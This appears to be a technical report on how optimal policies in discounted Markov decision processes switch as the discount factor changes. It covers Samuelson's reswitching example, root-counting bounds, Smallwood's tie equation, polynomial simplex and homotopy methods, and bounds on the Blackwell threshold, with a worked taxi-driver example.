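The example mattered to economists because of a dispute over capital theory between Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The older account held that as interest rates fall, producers move to more "roundabout" techniques, which tie up labour for longer before it yields output. Joan Robinson had published a version of reswitching in 1956 under the name of the Ruth Cohen Curiosum, and according to *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, Samuelson's 1962 conditions for treating capital as a single aggregate assumed it away. In 1966 he conceded that the older account "cannot be universally valid". *The Reswitching Question*, a Mises Daily essay by a defender of the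 Austrian school, whose capital theory was one of the targets, quotes this concession and Samuelson's suspicion that the case is rare in a modern economy. The essay treats that suspicion as a vindication of the Austrians in practice. The historian of economics Mark Blaug concluded the opposite, calling reswitching the "final nail in the coffin" of their theory. The algebra is beyond dispute, but one small example can't show how often real techniques behave like this.

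Part of the older account still holds. If each unit of labour is weighted by its discount, the average time between labour and output is always 2 periods for A. For B it is 2.14 periods at γ = 1/2 and 1.86 at γ = 2/3. At both switches, the more patient producer moves to the technique whose labour comes earlier on average. This is the rule about average delay at a break point, reversed because the streams are costs. However, B is the more roundabout technique at the first switch but the less roundabout at the second, so no ranking of the two holds at every interest rate.

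### Descartes' rule of signs

Descartes' rule of signs limits how many times the ranking of two reward streams can switch as γ changes. Let dₜ be the reward of the second stream at step t minus that of the first, so the difference in value is d₀ + d₁γ + d₂γ² + …. The number of positive roots, counting a double root twice, is at most the number of sign changes in the list d₀, d₁, d₂, …, ignoring zeros. For a polynomial, the two numbers differ by an even number. Samuelson's list is 2, −7, 6, which has two sign changes, so his two techniques must tie either twice or not at all.

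If the list changes sign once, from minus to plus, the second stream gives less reward at first and more later. Let k be the last step with a negative entry, and divide the whole sum by γᵏ. As γ rises, the negative terms before step k move closer to zero because they have γ in the denominator, the term at step k stays constant, and the later positive terms grow. The divided sum therefore increases with γ and can cross zero only once. The agent should refuse the second stream below that point and accept it above.

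The general rule follows by removing one sign change at a time. Dividing the sum by a power of γ whose exponent lies between two steps with opposite signs, and then differentiating, gives a sum with one fewer sign change. By Rolle's theorem, a function has at most one more root than its derivative, so each sign change adds at most one root.

The bound also applies to infinite reward streams when γ is below 1. For the machine that its owner can run fast or slowly, the expected rewards of the slow policy minus those of the fast one are −1, 1.5, 0.25, 0.875, …, and all later differences are positive. The sequence changes sign only once, so the known switch at γ = 1/2 is the only one.

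Several sign changes allow several switches. A contract that costs 3, pays 22, costs 48 and pays 32 on successive steps is worth

(4γ − 1)(2γ − 1)(4γ − 3),

so an agent should accept it for γ between 1/4 and 1/2, refuse it between 1/2 and 3/4, and accept it again above 3/4. The same recipe works for any list of T points between 0 and 1. Multiplying out the factors gives a contract with T + 1 payments that changes from good to bad, or back, at exactly those points. Two policies are therefore enough to produce any number of switches, given a long enough stream.

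Counting sign changes in the running totals d₀, d₀ + d₁, d₀ + d₁ + d₂ and so on often gives a tighter bound on the number of switches. These totals are the coefficients of the difference in value divided by 1 − γ, which has the same roots between 0 and 1 as the difference itself. For example, a contract that costs 1, pays 3 and then costs 1 again has two sign changes, but its running totals are −1, 2 and 1, which change sign once. It has a single switch, at γ = 0.38, because the other root, 2.62, is too large to be a discount factor.

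### One decision among many streams

If the agent chooses once among k fixed streams, its best value at each γ is that of the highest polynomial. These highest values form a curve called the upper envelope. Labeling each piece of the envelope with its stream gives a list of labels from left to right. If no two streams tie more than s times, any two labels can take at most s + 1 alternating turns in this list, because the streams must tie between one turn and the next. Lists with this property in which no label immediately repeats are called Davenport–Schinzel sequences of order s.

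With s = 1 no stream can come back, so the envelope has at most k pieces. With s = 2 the pattern a, b, a, b is impossible, so some stream must appear only once. To see this, suppose every stream appears at least twice, and take the closest two pieces that belong to the same stream. Any stream that appears between them would also appear outside them, which would complete the forbidden pattern. Deleting the stream that appears once shortens the list by at most two, since its neighbours may merge, and repeating this gives at most 2k − 1 pieces. For any fixed s above 2 the limit grows only slightly faster than k. At s = 3 it is of the order of k times the inverse Ackermann function of k, which is below 5 for any k that could arise in practice.

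Three contracts and the option of refusing them all reach the limit for s = 2.

| Payments on successive steps | Worth accepting for γ between |
|---|---|
| −1, 7, −12 | 1/4 and 1/3 |
| −2, 7, −6 | 1/2 and 2/3 |
| −12, 31, −20 | 3/4 and 4/5 |

The second contract is Samuelson's choice again, since it amounts to using B in place of A. The three ranges don't overlap, so the envelope has seven pieces and six switches. Refusing is optimal in four separate ranges of γ, and adding more contracts with narrow ranges makes it optimal in as many separate ranges as one likes.

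### An upper bound for many states

In a model with m states, the agent has a choice of actions in many of them. The finiteness proof compares all pairs of policies, but comparing adjacent pairs is enough.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, compare adjacent policies using polynomials in the interest rate ρ of degree at most m − 1. The construction of these polynomials belongs with the bounds on the last switch. Each positive ρ corresponds to one γ, so two adjacent policies tie at no more than m − 1 discount factors, unless they tie at all of them. Allamigeon and colleagues also prove that the Blackwell threshold is a root of one of these polynomials. By a short argument, the same is true of every switch point.

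At a switch point, two policies f and g are both optimal but have different values at some other discount factor. We can turn f into g by changing the action in one state at a time. Every policy along the way is optimal at the switch point, because any combination of optimal actions forms an optimal policy. Since f and g have different values at some discount factor, so do at least two adjacent policies along the way. These two have equal values at the switch point but not at every discount factor, so the switch point is a root of their polynomial.

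With q actions in each state there are qᵐ policies, and each has m(q − 1) adjacent ones. Counting each pair once and allowing m − 1 ties for each gives

number of switch points ≤ ½ m(m − 1)(q − 1)qᵐ.

The taxi driver problem has 18 policies, which form 45 adjacent pairs with at most two ties each. This lowers the bound on the number of switches from 2,295 to 90, still far above the three that occur.

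*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives an older kind of bound on the number of different sets of optimal policies that can occur as γ varies. It uses visit distributions, which are lists of discounted visit counts. Steven Lippman showed in 1968 that two visit distributions can switch order in value at most 2m + 1 times, and the bound adds this up over all pairs and all starting states. For ten states with two actions each, it can reach about 110 million, while the bound from adjacent pairs is 46,080 switch points.

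Even the smaller bound is exponential, because the gain from changing the action in one state depends on the values of the states that come next, and therefore on the actions chosen in other states. With ten states and two actions per state, there are 512 ways to choose actions in the other nine states, and each combination can have its own polynomial. The bound counts the roots of all these polynomials. As γ rises, however, the agent uses only the combinations that are optimal for some γ, and there may be far fewer of these.

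### How many switches can really occur

The contract with T + 1 payments shows that the number of switches can grow at least in proportion to the number of states. The literature seems to contain no stronger lower bound stated for discounting. The closest results concern shortest paths in a graph whose edges have weight a + λb, where a and b vary from edge to edge and λ is a common parameter. The shortest path can change as λ changes.

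Patricia Carstensen proved that in some graphs with n vertices the shortest path changes at least n^(c log n) times, for some constant c > 0. This grows faster than any fixed power of n, but more slowly than 2ⁿ. According to *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025), Dan Gusfield gave an upper bound of the same order. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan later showed that the number of changes can also reach this order in planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. This refuted a conjecture of Nikolova's. For general linear programs, Murty showed that the number of changes in the optimal solution can be exponential in the number of variables, as *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010) notes. His result does not automatically apply to decision processes, because their linear programs have a special form.

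Carstensen's bound does carry over, by a small construction. Take a graph without cycles and replace each edge by two steps, the first costing b + εa and the second costing −b, where ε is a small positive number. At the discount factor γ = 1 − ελ the two steps together cost

b + εa − (1 − ελ)b = ε(a + λb),

which is the old cost of the edge times ε. With a = 1, b = 2, λ = 3 and ε = 0.01, for example, the agent pays 2.01 and then recovers 0.97 × 2 = 1.94, a net cost of 0.07, as the formula requires.

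Later edges in a path are also discounted for the steps before them, but this factor tends to 1 as ε shrinks. We can shift λ and pick one positive value in each range where a single path is strictly shortest. For small enough ε, the same path is still strictly best at the γ corresponding to each of these values, so the agent changes path at least as often as in the original problem. The new model has one state for each vertex and one for each edge, fewer than n² + n in all, so the number of switches still exceeds every fixed power of the number of states.

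This holds even when nothing in the model is random. All these switches are close to γ = 1, where a small increase in γ could change the optimal policy a very large number of times. There is still a wide gap between this lower bound and the exponential upper bound, and it is unclear whether random transitions would let the number of switches grow exponentially.

### When there are few switches or none

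Some models have no switches, whatever the rewards. This is true if all the actions in each state lead to the same distribution over next states, because the agent's choice then affects only the immediate reward. It is also true if rewards depend only on the state and the agent makes a single choice, which takes him straight to a state where he stays forever. Going to x rather than y is then worth γ/(1 − γ) times the difference in their rewards, which has the same sign at every γ between 0 and 1. A switch can occur if the alternative to x is to pass through y on the way to z. If y's reward is lower than x's and z's is higher, the agent chooses x when he is impatient and z when he is patient.

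If only c states offer a choice of action, the bound on the number of switches becomes ½ c(m − 1)(q − 1)qᶜ, which grows only in proportion to the number of states when c and q are fixed.

The transition probabilities alone cannot determine which policy becomes optimal as the discount factor rises, so any condition that determines this must involve the rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that if a set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some rewards at one discount factor, then at any other discount factor there are also rewards that make it exactly the optimal set.

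In stopping problems, where an agent receives a stream of gains and losses and decides when to quit, the optimal policy often moves in only one direction as γ rises. Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, recall that Arrow and Levhari proved in 1969 that a more patient agent never quits earlier if the stream is known and he can quit at any time for free. Quah and Strulovici extend this result to random streams and to payments on quitting that are never negative. In a finite model of this kind with T possible quitting dates after the first, the optimal date can change at most T times as γ rises.

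Greater patience can make an agent quit a project earlier if he isn't free to quit at any time. Suppose a project pays 1, then costs 2, then pays 3. If the agent must quit either at the start or after two steps, he compares 0 with 1 − 2γ, so he stays when γ is below 1/2 and quits at once when it is above. If he may quit at any time, quitting at the start is never best, because he can take the first payment and leave. He stays for all three steps instead of leaving after one exactly when −2γ + 3γ² is positive, which means γ is above 2/3. Greater patience now makes him stay longer. Samuelson's producer lacks this freedom because he must finish whichever technique he begins.

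Quah and Strulovici give an example in which an agent who can also influence the stream while it lasts again quits earlier when he is more patient. They show that the usual direction holds in continuous-time models where a single number, such as wealth or the capital stock, describes the state and the agent's utility rises with it. A more patient agent then works harder to raise that number, keeps it higher at every date and quits later. In such a growth model, greater patience means more capital at all times, as the older theory of capital held. The result does not apply to Samuelson's two techniques because they tie up labour at different dates, which no single number can rank at every interest rate.

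## Computing every switch point: from Smallwood in 1966 to parametric linear programming and path following

The polynomials used to prove the finiteness theorem can also locate the switch points. For the taxi driver, three small equations were enough, but only because they came in the right order (town 2, town 3, town 1). A general procedure has to find the order itself, without listing every policy. Richard Smallwood of Stanford developed such a procedure in *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*, and Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues describe how it works.

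### Smallwood's tie equation

Take a policy with transition matrix P and one-step rewards r, and consider a different action in one state. Write Δr for the new action's reward minus the old one's, and ΔP for the difference between their two rows of transition probabilities. The two adjacent policies tie when the reduced cost of the new action is zero:

Δr + γ ΔP (I − γP)⁻¹r = 0.

Multiplying by d(γ), the determinant of I − γP, turns this into a polynomial equation. The coefficients are cheap to find. Write d(γ) = 1 + c₁γ + … + cₘγᵐ, where m is the number of states, and recall that v = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …. In the product of d and v, the coefficient of γᵏ is

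Pᵏr + c₁Pᵏ⁻¹r + … + cₖr.

This is zero for every k ≥ m, because every matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). So m vectors describe the policy's value at every discount factor, and computing them takes on the order of m³ arithmetic operations. The polynomial for each alternative action then needs only one more multiplication by its row ΔP.

For the taxi policy (1,2,1), in which the driver cruises in towns 1 and 3 and uses the stand in town 2, d(γ) is (1 − γ)(1 − 5γ/8)(1 − γ/4). The stand in town 3 has Δr = −3, and its polynomial is

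−(1 − γ)(95γ² − 416γ + 192)/64.

The root at γ = 1 is outside the range, and the only root inside it is 0.524, the second switch point.

To find every switch point, the procedure starts with a policy that is optimal at the lower end of the range. For every other action in every state, it finds the next discount factor at which that action ties with the current one. The current policy remains optimal up to the lowest of these discount factors, where it switches to the tying action. The search then repeats with new polynomials. In the taxi problem, the radio call never ties with the current action, so only the stand can cause a switch.

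| Current policy | Stand in town 1 ties at | Stand in town 2 ties at | Stand in town 3 ties at |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | never | 0.139 | 0.813 |
| (1,2,1) | 0.760 | in use | 0.524 |
| (1,2,2) | 0.789 | in use | in use |

The discount factors at which two actions tie move whenever the policy changes, so the first row alone does not give the later switches. If the driver cruised in town 2 forever, queueing at the stand in town 3 would be the better choice only above 0.813. Once he queues in town 2, it is better above 0.524, because a trip to town 2 is then worth more. When he also queues in town 3, the tie for town 1 rises from 0.760 to 0.789, because he then loses less by ending up in town 3.

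According to Smallwood's theorem, neighbouring policies on the map differ in only one state. This holds only because the theorem allows regions of zero length. Suppose a model consists of two copies of the machine that its owner can run fast or slowly, with no way to get from one to the other. Both copies switch at γ = 1/2, so the optimal policies just below and just above 1/2 differ in two states. Between them, the map includes a policy that switches only one machine, and its region is the single point γ = 1/2.

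Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use the same equation in reverse to infer an agent's discount factor from its policy. Their algorithm finds every tie between the observed policy and its adjacent policies, keeps the ties at which the observed policy is optimal, and then tests whether that policy is also optimal at the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring ties. Given the taxi policy (1,2,1), it would find ties at 0.139, 0.524 and 0.760, discard 0.760 because using the stand in town 3 is already better at that discount factor, and return the range from 0.139 to 0.524. If a policy is optimal in several separate ranges, the algorithm returns all of them, and it does not need to map the regions of other policies.

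A single policy is usually consistent with a wide range of γ, so they also simulated an agent whose rewards and transition probabilities changed 20 times while its discount factor stayed at 0.9. Intersecting the 20 ranges gave 0.87 to 0.90 for a model with 20 states and 5 actions, and 0.87 to 0.91 with 50 states and 7 actions. With 10 and with 100 states, both ends of the range rounded to 0.90. The test assumes that the agent learns an exactly optimal policy after every change and that the observer knows its rewards, so it checks the algorithm more than it models observing a real decision maker.

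### The linear programme of a discounted process

A linear programme maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. In 1960 D'Epenoux, De Ghellinck and Manne each connected linear programming with Markov decision processes. For a fixed γ, the programme chooses a number w(s) for each state and minimises their sum, subject to

w(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) for every state s and action a.

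Any w that meets these constraints is at least as large as the value of every policy in every state. The optimal value function meets them, so it is the solution. In each state, the constraint for an optimal action holds with equality.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value. Here the dual has one variable x(s,a) for each state and action, none of them negative. It maximises the sum of r(s,a)x(s,a) subject to one equation for each state j:

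Σₐ x(j,a) − γ Σ P(j|s,a) x(s,a) = 1,

where the second sum runs over all states s and actions a. If one agent starts in each state, x(s,a) is the discounted number of times that the agents are in state s and take action a. The equation says that visits to j are the one start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere.

With γ = 1/2 and one taxi starting in each town, policy (1,2,1) gives 19/11 discounted trips from town 1, 28/11 from town 2 and 19/11 from town 3, for a total of six. Multiplying these counts by their respective rewards of 8, 15 and 7 and adding gives 64.09, which equals the sum of the three towns' values.

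The simplex method solves linear programmes by moving between basic solutions, which have at most as many non-zero variables as there are equations. In this dual, a basic solution has exactly one positive x(s,a) in each state, so it defines a policy. Each simplex step, called a pivot, replaces the action in one state, which gives an adjacent policy. The method chooses the new action by its reduced cost, which is the one-step gain used throughout this report, up to sign and scale.

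Parametric linear programming follows a solution as one parameter of the problem changes, but its standard form does not fit γ, which appears in the constraint matrix. Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016), in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes*, point out that textbooks mostly let the parameter enter only the objective or the right-hand side of the constraints. The basis matrix then stays fixed, so the solution or its reduced costs change linearly with the parameter, and a single division finds the next change of basis.

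Some questions about decision processes do have this form. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies a trade-off between mean and variance through a parameter y that enters linearly, and the optimal policy again stays the same between critical points. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) lets the transition probabilities differ from their estimates by an amount ξ. It starts at ξ = 0 and follows the worst case from one breakpoint to the next, with the worst case changing linearly in between.

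The discount factor γ multiplies the transition probabilities in the linear program's constraint matrix. For a given policy, the matrix to invert is I − γP, where P holds the policy's transition probabilities, so the inverse and the reduced costs are nonlinear functions of γ. According to Avrachenkov and colleagues, Robert Jeroslow was perhaps the first to treat changes in the whole constraint matrix, in 1973. He proposed running the simplex method with functions of the parameter in place of numbers.

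### Simplex steps with polynomials

Hordijk and colleagues applied this idea to the discount factor in work dating from 1981. They multiply every constraint by 1 + ρ, so the interest rate ρ appears only on the diagonal of the matrix, in entries such as 1/2 + ρ. The simplex method keeps its working data in a table called the tableau, whose entries are here ratios of two polynomials in ρ. All entries have the same denominator, the determinant of the current policy's matrix, so the method stores that polynomial once and a numerator for each entry.

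The run goes from very impatient to very patient:

1. Put the action with the largest one-step reward into the solution for each state. This policy is optimal for all large enough ρ, which corresponds to γ near 0.
2. For each action not in use, find the largest ρ below the current one at which its reduced cost reaches zero and then changes sign. The highest of these values is the next switch point.
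3. Pivot. The action that reached zero replaces the action in use in the same state.
4. Repeat from the switch point downwards, and stop when no reduced cost changes sign before ρ = 0. The policy in the tableau is then Blackwell optimal.

The pivot uses an exact division that keeps the polynomials small. The pivot entry's numerator becomes the new common denominator, and the old denominator takes its place. An entry with numerator p, outside the pivot row and column, becomes (pq − rs)/n, where q is the pivot's numerator, r and s are the entries that share a row or column with both, and n is the old denominator. For example, when cruising enters the solution for town 1, the pivot is 1/2 + ρ. The entry for the stand in town 1, in the row for town 2, is −3/4 and becomes

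(−3/4)(1/2 + ρ) − (15/16 + ρ)(−1/4) = −9/64 − ρ/2.

The old denominator was 1, so the division changes nothing here. In later pivots the division always gives a polynomial, and the numerators have degree at most m, or m + 1 for reduced costs. Without the division, the degrees could double at every step.

With cruising in every town, the reduced cost of the stand in town 2 has the numerator

ρ⁴ − (71/16)ρ³ − (645/64)ρ² − (297/64)ρ = ρ(ρ + 3/4)(ρ + 1)(ρ − 99/16).

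In this tableau a positive reduced cost is a loss, the opposite of the sign convention for gains. The numerator is positive when ρ is above 99/16, or about 6.19, and negative when ρ is below it, so the stand enters the basis at that value. The same method gives the other two switch points in the published run, at ρ of about 0.91 and 0.27.

To find the roots, the method uses Sturm's theorem, which counts the distinct real roots of a polynomial in an interval without solving for them. It builds a sequence from the polynomial, its derivative and the negated remainders of successive divisions. The number of roots in the interval is the number of sign changes along the sequence at the left end minus the number at the right end. For 95γ² − 416γ + 192, the sequence has signs +, −, + at γ = 0 and −, −, + at γ = 1, so the number of sign changes falls from two to one and there is one root in between.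 Repeatedly halving the interval and counting again locates the root to within any tolerance ε.

If two reduced costs reach zero together, the method pivots on one of them, finds that the next region has zero length, and pivots on the other. Where a reduced cost touches zero without changing sign, as with a contract worth −(2γ − 1)², the policy can stay as it is. Sturm's count includes this root, so a program has to check the reduced cost's sign beyond it. After each pivot, the action just dropped has a reduced cost of exactly zero at one end of the new interval. Sturm's theorem requires a non-zero value there, so a program must divide out that root before applying it.

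Let A be the number of state-action pairs. Setting up the first tableau takes on the order of Am⁴ operations, each pivot takes Am³, and the search for roots in each region takes Am² log₂(1/ε). By the same paper's count, Smallwood's method needs only m³ + Am² log₂(1/ε) for each region, so it takes fewer operations when there are many states. Hordijk and colleagues claim that their method has the advantage of reaching a Blackwell optimal policy, while Smallwood's covers only a range that ends below 1. This advantage is limited, because the current policy is Blackwell optimal if none of Smallwood's polynomials has a root between the last tie and 1. The algorithm of Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues tests for this with one midpoint. *Solving infinite horizon discounted Markov decision process problems* (White, 1989) returns to the problem of a range of discount factors and cites Smallwood's paper.

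Size is the main limit on the tableau. Howard's automobile replacement problem, for example, has a tableau with 40 rows and 800 variables. Each of its 32,000 entries is a polynomial of degree 40, which makes about 1.3 million coefficients. Hordijk and colleagues thought a 1985 mainframe could presumably handle it but recommended methods that exploit the structure of the problem. A computer today can handle it easily, but with 1,000 states and ten actions in each, a single pivot would take on the order of 10¹³ operations. If the coefficients are kept as exact fractions, they grow longer with every pivot, but rounding them can shift the roots of a high-degree polynomial a long way. The number of pivots equals the number of regions when changes come one at a time, and that number has no polynomial bound in the number of states.

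### Following the path numerically

A homotopy method can also follow the path from γ = 0 upwards using ordinary numbers. It starts from a problem with an easy solution and gradually changes that problem into the one of interest, tracking the solution along the way. At γ = 0 the optimal policy is greedy. If two actions tie for the largest immediate reward, the one with the larger expected next reward is better for small positive γ, and later rewards break any remaining ties in the same way.

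Along the path the policy stays fixed while its value moves at the rate that also gave the bounds on the optimal value,

dv/dγ = P(I − γP)⁻¹v.

The reduced cost of an alternative action is Δr + γΔPv, so its rate of change with respect to γ is ΔPv + γΔP(dv/dγ). These two values give an estimate of the discount factor at which each reduced cost will reach zero.

At γ = 16/115, or about 0.139, the taxi driver has just switched to the taxi stand in town 2. The values of the three towns are 9.56, 17.26 and 8.53, and the formula gives slopes of 13.25, 18.74 and 12.98.

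| Alternative action | Gain at γ = 0.139 | Slope of the gain | Straight-line estimate of the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand in town 1 | −4.71 | 4.30 | above 1 |
| Cruise in town 2 | 0 | −7.87 | none |
| Stand in town 3 | −2.41 | 4.63 | 0.659 |

The driver has just dropped cruising in town 2. The gain from cruising there is zero at the switch and falls after it, which confirms that the change was right. The stand in town 3 comes next, but the estimate of 0.659 for its switch point is too high because its gain curves upwards. Solving the three value equations again at 0.659 gives a gain of 1.31 and a slope of 11.03, which puts the tie at 0.541. Two more rounds give 0.5246 and 0.5243, which is the second switch point. This is Newton's method, and each round requires solving one small linear system.

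At a discount factor of 0.5243, the gain from the stand in town 1 is still −2.44, so the policy changes only in town 3. The value of town 3 is 18.27 under both policies, but its slope jumps from 48.2 to 57.6. The next stretch of the path starts from these values with the new slopes and ends at 0.789.

Higher derivatives make the estimates better. Feinberg and He show that the kth derivative of the value, divided by k!, is Qᵏv with Q = P(I − γP)⁻¹. The value of the same policy at a larger discount factor γ′ is therefore

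v + (γ′ − γ)Qv + (γ′ − γ)²Q²v + ….

The series converges for every γ′ between γ and 1, because the size of its kth term is at most ((γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ))ᵏ times the size of v. One matrix inverse therefore determines the value at every γ′ in this range. In the taxi problem, keeping the second-order term changes the first estimate for town 3 from 0.659 to 0.547.

A method that checks the reduced costs only at selected discount factors can miss a narrow region, such as the one where Samuelson's technique B is cheaper, but Sturm's root count would detect it.

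The bounds of Feinberg and He can show that a step from γ to γ′ skips no switch point. Under a fixed policy with Dobrushin coefficient δ, the spread between the highest and lowest state values grows by a factor of at most (1 − δγ)/(1 − δγ′). An action that shifts a share τ of the transition probability can gain at most Δr plus γ′τ times the spread. For policy (1,2,1), δ is 5/8 and the spread at 0.139 is 8.73. The stand in town 3 shifts half of the probability and lowers the immediate reward by 3, so it cannot tie before γ = 0.512, close to the true 0.524. Of the other actions, the radio call in town 3 has the lowest such limit, 0.450, so a step from 0.139 to 0.450 would miss no tie with any of these actions. The bound cannot rule out a return to cruising in town 2, since that gain starts at zero, but the tie polynomial for that action can, because it has no other root.

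Each evaluation along the path takes on the order of m³ operations to solve the value equations and Am to check the actions. With 1,000 states and ten actions in each, that is about 10⁹ operations, compared with 10¹³ for one pivot of the polynomial tableau. The saving comes from giving up exact polynomials, and it shrinks if the path has many switch points close together, as in the models built from Carstensen's graphs.

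### When the interest rate is close to zero

Someone who wants only the last policy on the path might hope to set γ = 1 and solve one linear programme. Avrachenkov and colleagues show what goes wrong. Multiply all values by 1 − γ so that they stay finite, and write V for the result. The constraints become

(1 + ρ)V(s) − Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) ≥ ρ r(s,a).

At ρ = 0 the rewards disappear, so the programme at the limit is not the limit of the programmes. The repair is to write V = V₀ + ρV₁ and compare terms of the same order in ρ. The terms without ρ give V₀(s) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a)V₀(s′), and the terms in ρ give

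V₀(s) + V₁(s) − Σ P(s′|s,a)V₁(s′) ≥ r(s,a).

Together these are the linear programme for the long-run average reward, which Hordijk and Kallenberg had found by a different method in 1979, nearly two decades after the one for discounted reward. Its solution has the best average reward but may not be Blackwell optimal. For example, a contract that costs 1, pays 2 and costs 1 on successive steps is worth −(1 − γ)², so refusing it is better at every discount factor below 1. Yet taking and refusing it give the same average reward, and even the same undiscounted total.

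Rational functions settle such cases without taking a limit. A ratio of polynomials in ρ is positive for all small enough ρ > 0 exactly when the lowest-order non-zero coefficients of its numerator and denominator have the same sign. Hordijk and colleagues use this test to run the simplex method directly for ρ near 0, without computing any intervals. With cruising in every town, the lowest-order coefficient for the stand in town 2 is −297/64, which shows without root-finding that the stand is better for all small ρ. If each pivot is chosen by the largest gain near ρ = 0, the method goes from (1,1,1) to (2,2,2) in three pivots.

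An older method, by Miller and Veinott in 1969, expands each policy's value as a Laurent series, a power series in ρ that also has a term in 1/ρ. The first coefficient is the average reward, and policy improvement compares the others in turn until two policies differ. For the contract worth −(1 − γ)², the comparison must reach the term in ρ². Veinott proved that the comparison can stop after a number of terms proportional to the number of states. Hordijk and colleagues give a worst-case operation count of m⁷ for this method and Am³ for one pivot of their own, but a complete run of theirs may need many pivots. In 2002 Filar, Altman and Avrachenkov published an asymptotic simplex method that uses Laurent series in place of rational functions.

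*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) criticizes existing algorithms as complicated because they require either a field of power series or nested optimality equations solved in sequence. It proposes solving an ordinary discounted problem instead, with a γ known to lie above the Blackwell threshold. This is simple if the threshold is moderate, but a γ extremely close to 1 is hard to handle accurately in ordinary computer arithmetic.

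Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025), in *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions*, tested solution methods on a deterministic model with two states as γ approached 1. Value iteration took 0.1 seconds at γ = 1 − 10⁻³ and about 1,800 seconds at 1 − 10⁻⁷, roughly ten times longer for each extra 9 in γ. Their linear programming solver returned wrong answers from 1 − 10⁻⁸. Policy iteration worked until 1 − 10⁻¹⁷, where the matrix became singular. Standard 16-digit arithmetic rounds that number to exactly 1, so no method that stores γ this way could go further. Rounding can erase small differences between policies much earlier. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹, the contract above is worth −10⁻¹⁸, which is lost when added to payments of 1 and 2.

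Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan avoid the problem by running policy iteration with rational functions, which they compare near γ = 1. For models without randomness, their algorithms use a number of arithmetic operations that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the rewards have. For general models, the expected number of operations is at most a polynomial times exp(O(√(m log m))). This is the best known bound that does not depend on the length of the numbers, but it is a poor guide to practical running time. For m = 100 states, √(m log m) is about 21, and e²¹ is already about 10⁹.

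### Games between two players

Some of this carries over to turn-based games, in which each state belongs to one of two opponents. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) defines Blackwell optimal strategies for both players, which stay optimal for all discount factors above a threshold. Strategy improvement must stop because a game with n states has at most nⁿ strategies and the values move strictly in one direction at each step. Path following still works as long as only one reduced cost reaches zero at a time, because then only the player who owns that state has to change action.

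If the players move at the same time, the sharp switches can disappear. Suppose each of two players picks 1 or 2. If both pick 1, they play again on the next step. If both pick 2, the game ends with nothing, and if they differ, it ends and the second player pays the first 1. The best strategies are random, and the value v of the game solves γv² − 2v + 1 = 0, so

v = (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ.

The first player should pick 1 with probability v, which rises smoothly from 1/2 at γ = 0 towards 1, so no strategy stays optimal over an interval of γ. The polynomial tableau does not work here either, because v contains a square root and is not a ratio of polynomials in γ. A numerical homotopy can still follow the curve. In games where the players' interests are not strictly opposed, a path of equilibria can turn back, so that γ has to fall for a while before it rises again. A method that only increases γ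 would lose the path there.

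## How close to 1 the last switch can lie: bounds from 1996 to 2026

The taxi driver's last switch comes at γ = 0.789, so solving a single discounted problem at γ = 0.8 gives the optimal policy for every larger γ as well. The same shortcut works in any finite model for any γ above the Blackwell threshold. Finding the threshold exactly takes the kind of computation the shortcut is meant to avoid, but a formula for a discount factor guaranteed to exceed it would be enough.

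The closer that discount factor is to 1, the more computation or experience the shortcut requires. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the known upper bound on the number of rounds of policy iteration grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). If the agent has to learn the probabilities and rewards from experience, the amount of experience some methods need grows with the cube of the horizon. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound on rounds by about 10 and the experience those methods need by about 1,000.

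### Why the data need limited precision

A bound on the last switch cannot depend on the number of states alone. Suppose an agent can give up 1 now to receive ε on every later step. The offer is worth −1 + εγ/(1 − γ) = −1 + ε/ρ, where ρ = (1 − γ)/γ is the interest rate, so the agent should accept when ρ is below ε. Making ε small enough puts the switch as close to γ = 1 as we like, in a model with three states and no reward larger than 1. Small probabilities have the same effect: if the agent gives up 1 for a probability p of receiving 1 on every later step, the switch is at ρ = p. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* proves that, in general, a bound on the threshold must depend on how finely the rewards and probabilities can vary.

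The bounds therefore use three numbers, m, W and K. The model has m states, its rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and every transition probability is a multiple of 1/K. An analyst who estimates each probability from 100 observations has K = 100. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so fractional rewards can be converted to whole numbers. For the taxi driver, multiplying the one-step rewards by 4 and subtracting 38 gives whole numbers from −27 to 26. His model has m = 3, W = 27 and K = 16.

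### Average reward and finer criteria

An analyst may not need a Blackwell optimal policy. The expansion that Miller and Veinott introduced in 1969 gives a scale of weaker requirements. For small ρ, the value of a policy in each state is

v = V₋₁/ρ + V₀ + V₁ρ + V₂ρ² + …,

where V₋₁ is the long-run average reward. V₀ is that average plus the bias, which is what the policy earns in total above or below its average. For the machine that its owner can run fast or slowly, the slow policy is worth 4/ρ + 4 when the machine is working. The fast policy is worth 10/(3ρ) + 40/9 + 10ρ/27 + …. Running it fast gives the larger bias, 10/9 against 0, but the smaller average, 10/3 against 4, and the average decides the matter once ρ is small.

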